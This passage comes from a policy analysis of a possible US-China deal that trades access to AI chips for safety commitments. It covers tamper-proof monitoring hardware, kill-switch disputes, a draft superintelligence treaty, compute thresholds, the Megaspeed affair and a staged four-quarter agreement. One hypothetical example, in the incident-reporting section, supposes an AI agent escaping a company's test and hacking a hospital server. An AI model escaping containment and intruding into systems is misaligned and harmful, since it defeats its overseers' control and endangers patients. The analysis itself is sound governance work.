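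A match is good evidence that the recorded run took place, but the developer would have to account for the rest of the chips' time to show that there were no other runs. The inspector would also need to see the training data and parameters, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a simpler "guarantee processor", which would monitor all data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. The guarantee processors in a cluster would combine their readings and issue a signed statement, such as that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, without disclosing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would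 erase its secret keys so that it could no longer sign statements. It could also be designed to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The device could also enforce rules. It might block large jobs run without a current licence, or stop working if the owner had not installed an update for three months.

Companies already sell parts of this system. Confidential computing, which encrypts data inside the chip and can verify some facts about the software, was available on Nvidia's chips by April 2025. But it did not yet work across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands of them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers can build some version of the full device, but expect early versions to be less secure. A rival government would have physical possession of the chips and years to look for flaws.

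| Method | What it could show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Register and site visits | Which chips are in which building | In use, but hard to carry out in China |
| Signed reports from chips | A chip's identity and reported location | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Proposed, would need new firmware and landmarks |
| Hardware fingerprints | That the right chip is answering | Small tests |
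| Confidential computing | Some facts about the software, without exposing the data | On sale, limited to single chips in April 2025 |
| Sealed chips with guarantee processors | That a model stayed under a training limit | A design |

### China's objections to a hidden switch

Beijing objected to tracking before any American law required it. In the summer of 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get in. The American Bazaar traces the summons to American calls for chips that can verify their location. Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the defence bill.

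Nvidia responded in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

A chip can answer a timing signal without giving anyone the power to switch it off. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops chips from working outside a permitted area, according to text quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But Beijing has good reason to suspect that tracking would lead to control. In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported. The device that Petrie and colleagues propose could do the same.

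A shut-off switch would be very useful to Washington in a chips-for-safety deal because it would let the seller withdraw most of the value of chips already delivered, much as it can with rented ones. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 44% towards 7%. But Beijing would have as much reason to distrust these chips as rented ones.

Petrie and colleagues would address this distrust by publishing the whole design for anyone to inspect and letting a group of states control changes to the rules. China could belong to that group. But if shutting down China's chips required its consent, Beijing could veto its own punishment. Shared control might suit a treaty in which both countries accept the same limits, but it would be much less useful to a seller that wants to be able to shut down chips it has sold.

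### A draft agreement with limits for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with such common limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Developers could train models freely with up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10^24 the treaty would prohibit training. This ceiling is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Companies could still run models they already had.

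The rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. H100s are Nvidia chips about as fast as the H200, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 16 chips would need five years to reach the prohibited level but only 18 days to reach the monitored one. The rule would therefore be much better at preventing banned runs than at preventing smaller runs from escaping monitoring.

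To find chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspicious site. Scher and colleagues don't think remote checks are good enough yet, so they would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Inspections could become less frequent as tamper-resistant hardware improved. The agreement would also cover chips already in use. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

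The draft would also trade access to compute for membership. Only members could own or run AI chips powerful enough to matter, and one reward for joining would be access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, that their thresholds are guesses, that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. A chips-for-safety deal could use the same inspections with a much higher limit, such as 10^26 operations, which would let inspectors safely ignore a cluster of 16 chips.

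### Chips that nobody supplied

A seller can attach conditions to the chips it sells, but not to chips that China makes or smuggles in. Even if Washington perfectly monitored 200,000 licensed H200s, a Chinese developer could follow the rules on those and do a forbidden training run on other chips. Deals that cover only supplied chips therefore have the same weakness as item-specific safeguards on nuclear material. A limit on a country's largest training run needs something closer to full-scope safeguards.

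The unmonitored stock is probably large enough to matter. At the low end of the earlier estimate, smugglers have brought in 750,000 chips. If those chips are about as fast as H200s, a developer that linked a tenth of them could reach 10^26 operations in about 39 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huawei has also allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

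A national count would have to be extremely accurate. If China had a million AI chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could still perform the example run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The count could be less accurate if the limit were higher, since the same chips would need 289 days to reach 10^26 operations.

Counting new Chinese chips is probably feasible if Beijing cooperates, because few factories can make them and inspectors could record what leaves each one. But the count would reveal Huawei's true output, which is one of Beijing's most valuable secrets in the negotiation. American estimates of that output differ fourfold.

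Smuggled chips are harder to check, because their owners hide them and even the Chinese government may not know where they all are. The United States could offer an amnesty that let anyone who registered a smuggled chip keep it and buy spare parts. That would reward smuggling, and it would persuade only owners who valued legal supplies more than secrecy.

Washington could settle for a promise about the supplied chips alone, for example that nobody will use licensed H200s for a run above 10^26 operations. Records and inspections would give it a reasonable chance of enforcing that. But the promise would restrain China only if China's other chips were too few or too poor to do the same job. That may be true of some companies, but probably not of the country as a whole.

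### What a count of operations misses

Even a complete count measures only how much arithmetic a developer used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After a little over three years at that rate, a developer would need only 10^24 operations to reach the ability that now takes 3.5 × 10^25. To keep ability under the same limit, governments would have to lower both the cap on operations and the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored every year. An allowance of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

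Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might have no warning of the next jump. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and progress could speed up as AI does more of the research.

Developers can also improve a model without a large training total. They can distil a stronger model into it, let it reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt millions of problems and then train it on its successes. Most of the computation in the last method goes into producing attempts, so it looks much like ordinary use. A treaty would have to specify whether those operations count towards the limit.

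Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Checking research is much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can describe a better training method in a few pages. China would also be very unlikely to let foreign officials question its scientists in return for H200s.

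A chips-for-safety deal could instead use the number of operations in a training run to trigger other duties. A developer whose run exceeded, say, 10^25 operations would have to test the model and report the scores, and the two governments could lower that threshold each year. Inspectors would still miss a developer efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

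## Could each side trust the other, and how could a deal be staged?

Inspectors could show that a Chinese developer had kept its promises, but they couldn't make Washington keep supplying it with compute. Before accepting limits, Beijing would want to know who in the American government could end the supply, and how easily. Washington would want to know whether Beijing controls the companies and agencies it would be signing for.

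### What a president can promise

An American president could start or end a chips-for-safety deal almost alone. The Commerce Department can revoke a licence without notice, and the 2018 export control law exempts such decisions from the procedure companies normally use to challenge a government agency in court. If Alibaba built a product on licensed American compute and then lost access, neither Alibaba nor its supplier would be likely to persuade a judge to restore it.

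A more formal agreement would be harder to undo, but also harder to make.

| Form | Who must approve it in Washington | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Executive understanding | The president | The president, or the next one, drops it |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Congress passes another statute, or officials refuse licences that the law merely allows |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | A president withdraws, or Congress passes a statute that overrides it in American law |

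A statute would protect Beijing best against a change of president, if it required officials to issue licences once China had met the conditions. Congress probably wouldn't go that far, since even its terms for nuclear trade with China left each licensing decision to officials. An executive understanding is by far the most likely form, but the Iran deal that President Trump left in 2018 was also an executive understanding.

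Since January 2025 the Trump administration has imposed at least four large restrictions on technology for China, or about one every six months. They covered the H20 chip, chip-design software, subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and rented compute. It lifted or suspended each of the first three within about three months. This record makes American promises less valuable, because any access granted may be withdrawn within months, and it weakens American threats, because Beijing can expect the next round of talks to restore whatever it loses.

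### What Congress could stop

The defence bill that Congress was completing in early December 2026 would take part of the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills due to be added to it, contains the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales. According to Faisal, the act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the act became law at the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

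The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and take over in January. This may change little on chips. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, already supports tighter rules, and that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, apparently does too. Trump could veto the defence bill, but in January 2021 Congress overrode his veto of an earlier one.

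The 30-day review would probably constrain a president less than the ban would. Congress has a similar right to review large arms sales, but to block one it must pass a resolution that the president can veto. It has never stopped a sale that way, and in 2019 Trump vetoed three such resolutions on arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If the chip review worked the same way, opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to block a licence that the president wanted. The law might even make a smaller offer more believable, because if Congress banned Blackwells and deliberately left H200s open to licensing, Beijing would have slightly more reason to think that H200 access could last.

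Opinion in Washington had looked quite different a few weeks earlier. On 20 October, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI had stopped pressing for strict controls. A lobbyist explained that there was "no appetite to challenge the president". A scandal about a cloud company in Singapore followed, and by 3 December Senator Tim Scott had signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

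### The Megaspeed affair

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice disclosed in a joint statement in November 2026 that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was diverting Nvidia chips to China. In 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence.

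The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its export-control inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out both sides. Unnamed officials say Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau runs export controls. The Justice Department later requested and received the case. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges.

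In early November 2026, news broke of a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Huang resigned on 12 November, and four days later the administration released the rule on rented compute. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably hastened the rule rather than caused it, because officials had been studying Chinese rentals since at least August.

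Nvidia's chair ruled out Huang's return on 18 November, but the board reinstated him five days later (Martin, *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*, 2026). Nvidia said its directors had received input from "senior levels" of the US government and were confident that he posed no security risk. Trump called the decision "correct and proper" (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). On the same day, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its export blacklist. Officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

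The US blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after the investigation began, and only once the case had become a public embarrassment. Rhodium Group reports that the listing had stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that Washington had also held back from blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A Chinese developer could reasonably hope for a similar delay if it broke a safety promise, but it could still lose access over an American scandal in which it had no part, even if it kept its promises.

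Blacklisting would also be a poor penalty for a small breach, because adding a company to the list is much easier than removing one. Representatives of four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, under the procedure described in the Federal Register (2024). If all five vote and each independently has an 80% chance of favouring a proposal, they would approve an addition 94% of the time and a removal only 33% of the time. A developer that corrected its mistake might therefore stay on the list for years.

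### Companies and allies who must go along

According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Since a licence doesn't oblige a company to sell, Washington would need contracts with the companies that own the chips before it promised anything to Beijing.

Washington also needs its allies to keep withholding chipmaking equipment, because China would have less to lose from a broken deal if it could buy the machines to make its own chips. The MATCH Act, another of the three bills, would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government would have a lot to lose by agreeing.

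Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) made a similar criticism of the 15% revenue share. Washington had persuaded the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept large losses for security, then undermined its case by selling exceptions for cash. Safety commitments would be easier to defend to allies than a cash payment because they also protect people in allied countries. But Washington would have to bring the allies into the talks early and give them the same test results and incident reports it receives.

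### Could Beijing bind its own side?

Beijing firmly controls its large AI companies. In 2026 it kept them from importing hundreds of thousands of H200s that they badly wanted. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's biggest ride-hailing service, days after the company listed in New York. It has been less able, or less willing, to control smaller firms, some of which kept exporting missile parts in the 1990s. A deal limited to perhaps ten named developers would therefore be much more credible than one covering everybody in China who trains a model.

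Chinese law already requires some of what Washington would ask for. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Most of those risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and few involve pathogens or hacking. Still, China has a regulator that can delay a release and companies used to submitting test results, so adding biology and hacking tests would be a fairly small administrative change.

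Incident reporting also has a basis in Chinese law. Since November 2025, network operators have had to tell the authorities about serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. If the deal gave Beijing three days to inform Washington, Chinese officials would usually have at least 68 hours left to decide what to send. But an operator may not think the rule applies when its own AI agent has broken into someone else's network.

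The 2023 measures exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover internal models and might not cover services sold only abroad. Beijing could add the weights of dangerous open-weight models to its technology export controls. It added certain recommendation algorithms in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

China's Cyberspace Administration can't supervise the army or the intelligence services. If a military laboratory ignored the deal, no Chinese court or newspaper would be likely to expose it. A promise about military AI would hold only as long as the Party leadership wanted to keep it. Washington would do better to leave military work out of the deal than to accept an assurance that nobody could test.

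MacCarthy sees signs that China's leadership is becoming more serious about the risks. In autumn 2026, an expert committee affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration published a report on frontier AI that assesses dangers in terms familiar to Western researchers. The report is useful evidence that Chinese and American experts could agree on tests, but it isn't binding on companies.

Neither government can offer the other much assurance beyond its own interest in the next exchange. Beijing may look steadier because Xi Jinping faces no term limit, while a new American president will take office in January 2029. But Xi can reverse a policy without asking a legislature, and after China promised to free trade in rare earths, Washington had to raise the issue again at two more summits.

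### A deal in four quarters

The two governments could start with exchanges small enough that neither would lose much if the other cheated. In the example below, American cloud companies rent H200s in Malaysian data centres to named Chinese developers, under the licences that the November rule requires. Each quarter, the number of chips doubles and China makes another promise. The figures are invented and are based on each chip averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second over the full 90 days.

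| Quarter | Chips rented | New promise | Total operations by the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Send test scores and a fingerprint 30 days before publishing a model's weights | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 20,000 | Report incidents that reach foreign systems within three days of discovery | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 40,000 | Publish no weights of models above an agreed score for biology or hacking | 2.2 × 10^26 |
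| 4 | 80,000 | Test any model trained on the rented chips with more than 10^25 operations before using it, even internally | 4.7 × 10^26 |

The first promise is easy to check and requires little of developers. The ban on publishing dangerous weights is just as easy to check, but it comes third because nobody can undo a breach. By then, a breach would put 80,000 of China's chips at risk in the following quarter, compared with 20,000 if the ban came first. The last promise covers internal models, which outsiders normally can't see, but the cloud company would at least know that a customer had used enough compute for a large training run.

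The promises in the first three quarters would apply to both countries, since Beijing insists on equal treatment. This would be awkward for Washington, because either American developers would have to share their test scores voluntarily or Congress would have to require it, and limiting open weights would contradict the administration's policy of encouraging them.

Each quarter's access would end automatically unless Washington renewed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has already relaxed a control this way. After the Busan summit, it suspended its rule on subsidiaries until 9 November 2026, when the rule would return unless officials extended the suspension. An end date lets Washington punish a breach by not renewing access, which matters if lobbying can stall a penalty for months. But Washington could also use the end date to demand something new every 90 days. The agreement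 should therefore require it to renew unless it gives a reason from a short agreed list.

If the 30-day congressional review became law and covered rentals, four separate licences could require four reviews, and each review could draw the deal into some other dispute. A single licence for the year, with quarterly releases written into it, might need only one review.

A joint commission would handle disputes. It might have three members from each country and a technical staff from a third country acceptable to both. The staff would hold the fingerprints, test scores and rental records. The commission would have 14 days to establish the facts, but it would not decide the penalty, because that would require both governments' agreement and the guilty one could block it.

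The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission of this kind in 1972 for their arms control agreements. It settled some technical questions quietly, but could do little when one side denied an obvious violation. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences forbade it. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

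A snapback clause lets one side restore earlier terms if the other keeps denying a breach. Under the Iran deal, one party's complaint could restore United Nations sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. In a chips-for-safety deal, either government could return to the previous quarter's terms without the other's consent once the 14 days had passed. The United States would cut the number of chips, and China would drop its latest safety commitment.

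### A late incident report

Suppose that on day 10 of the second quarter an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into a hospital's server in Canada. The company notices on day 40. Beijing reports the incident on day 52, nine days after the deadline but before the hospital has noticed anything.

Ending the deal over the delay would be foolish, because the report arrived and was useful, but ignoring the delay would teach Beijing that deadlines don't matter. The agreement could instead postpone the next increase by 30 days when a report is late but complete. China would then have 20,000 chips instead of 40,000 for the first month of the third quarter. It would lose 600,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day), a sixth of what it expected that quarter.

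Once Beijing has missed the deadline for reporting an incident, the penalty gives it a reason to stay silent, because a late report would lose it 600,000 chip-days for certain. If the penalty for concealment is the loss of the whole third quarter, or 3.6 million chip-days, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below 17%. If China would also lose the fourth quarter, the total rises to 10.8 million chip-days, and reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 5.6%. Outsiders might have about a 7% chance of discovering such an incident, so even the harsher penalty would be only just enough. A prompt report should carry no penalty, however bad the incident.

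The commission would also have to establish when the company discovered the escape. Beijing might say it was day 50, which would mean the report was on time. The company's internal alerts would show the real date, but the company could alter them before handing them over. A simpler rule would require a report within, say, 60 days of the incident. The commission wouldn't have to prove what the company knew, but a company that found the problem on the first day could wait two months to report it.

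### A law that stops the chips

Now suppose China has complied fully, but on day 30 of the third quarter Congress bans the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere. The president opposes the law but can't stop it. By then Chinese developers have used 3.9 million chip-days, or 29% of the 13.5 million planned for the year.

The agreement should treat any stoppage of compute as a failure to deliver, whatever its cause, and let China suspend its promises in response. If Congress passed a law blocking delivery, the White House would say that it had acted in good faith. Beijing would rightly reply that it had agreed to limits in return for compute, and that the reason for the stoppage makes no difference. If a new law excused non-delivery, Washington could escape any commitment through Congress, and China would need the same excuse for its own legislature, which the Party controls.

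If the deal ended, China would recover much of what it had given up. A developer that had held back a model's weights for 30 days could publish them, having lost a month. The cloud companies could refund unused rent. The agreement could also give customers two weeks to copy out their partly trained models, though Congress could forbid that too. But China could not take back the test scores and incident reports it had already sent.

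The United States would lose China's restraint just as it became valuable. The ban on publishing dangerous weights would have lasted a month, and a model released the day after it ended would stay in circulation permanently. Both governments might sensibly agree in advance to keep reporting incidents to each other whatever happened to the chips, because each gains from the other's warnings.

### What remains after access ends

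Staging limits how much either side can lose to a sudden breach. If Washington had sold China 80,000 H200s at the start, the chips would have done 29 million chip-days of work in the first year whether or not the deal survived. That is more than seven times what the developers had used by the time Congress stopped the rentals. Small steps also give each side evidence of whether the other is complying. After two quarters, Washington would know whether the test scores it received matched those from its own tests, and Beijing would know whether the chips had arrived on time.

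But nobody can recover compute that a developer has already used. The 3.9 million chip-days in the example equal about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model at the highest of the three limits considered earlier. The developer would keep that model and could use it to produce training data or help design its successor. A limit of 5,000 chips per customer would slow this down, but a customer could save a half-trained model at the end of one quarter and continue training it in the next. Any limit would therefore have to count all of that customer's use since the deal began.

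In the fourth and final quarter, China would have no further delivery to lose, so it would have little reason to keep its promises, and Washington would have little reason to trust them. The governments could avoid this by adding a new quarter at each renewal, so that a year of access always lay ahead. But they couldn't convincingly promise that as January 2029 approached, because the next US president might not want the deal.

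The steps also have to be large enough to interest Beijing. Even 80,000 rented H200s are only 13% of the number held in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in. Rented chips may appeal to Beijing more than imported ones, since they don't take customers from Huawei at home and the November rule has made them scarce. But if Beijing fears dependence as much as MacCarthy thinks, it might reject even a perfectly staged offer.

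Washington could reduce what China keeps by letting customers use the rented chips only to run finished models, not to train new ones they could take home. But Beijing has wanted American chips mainly for training.
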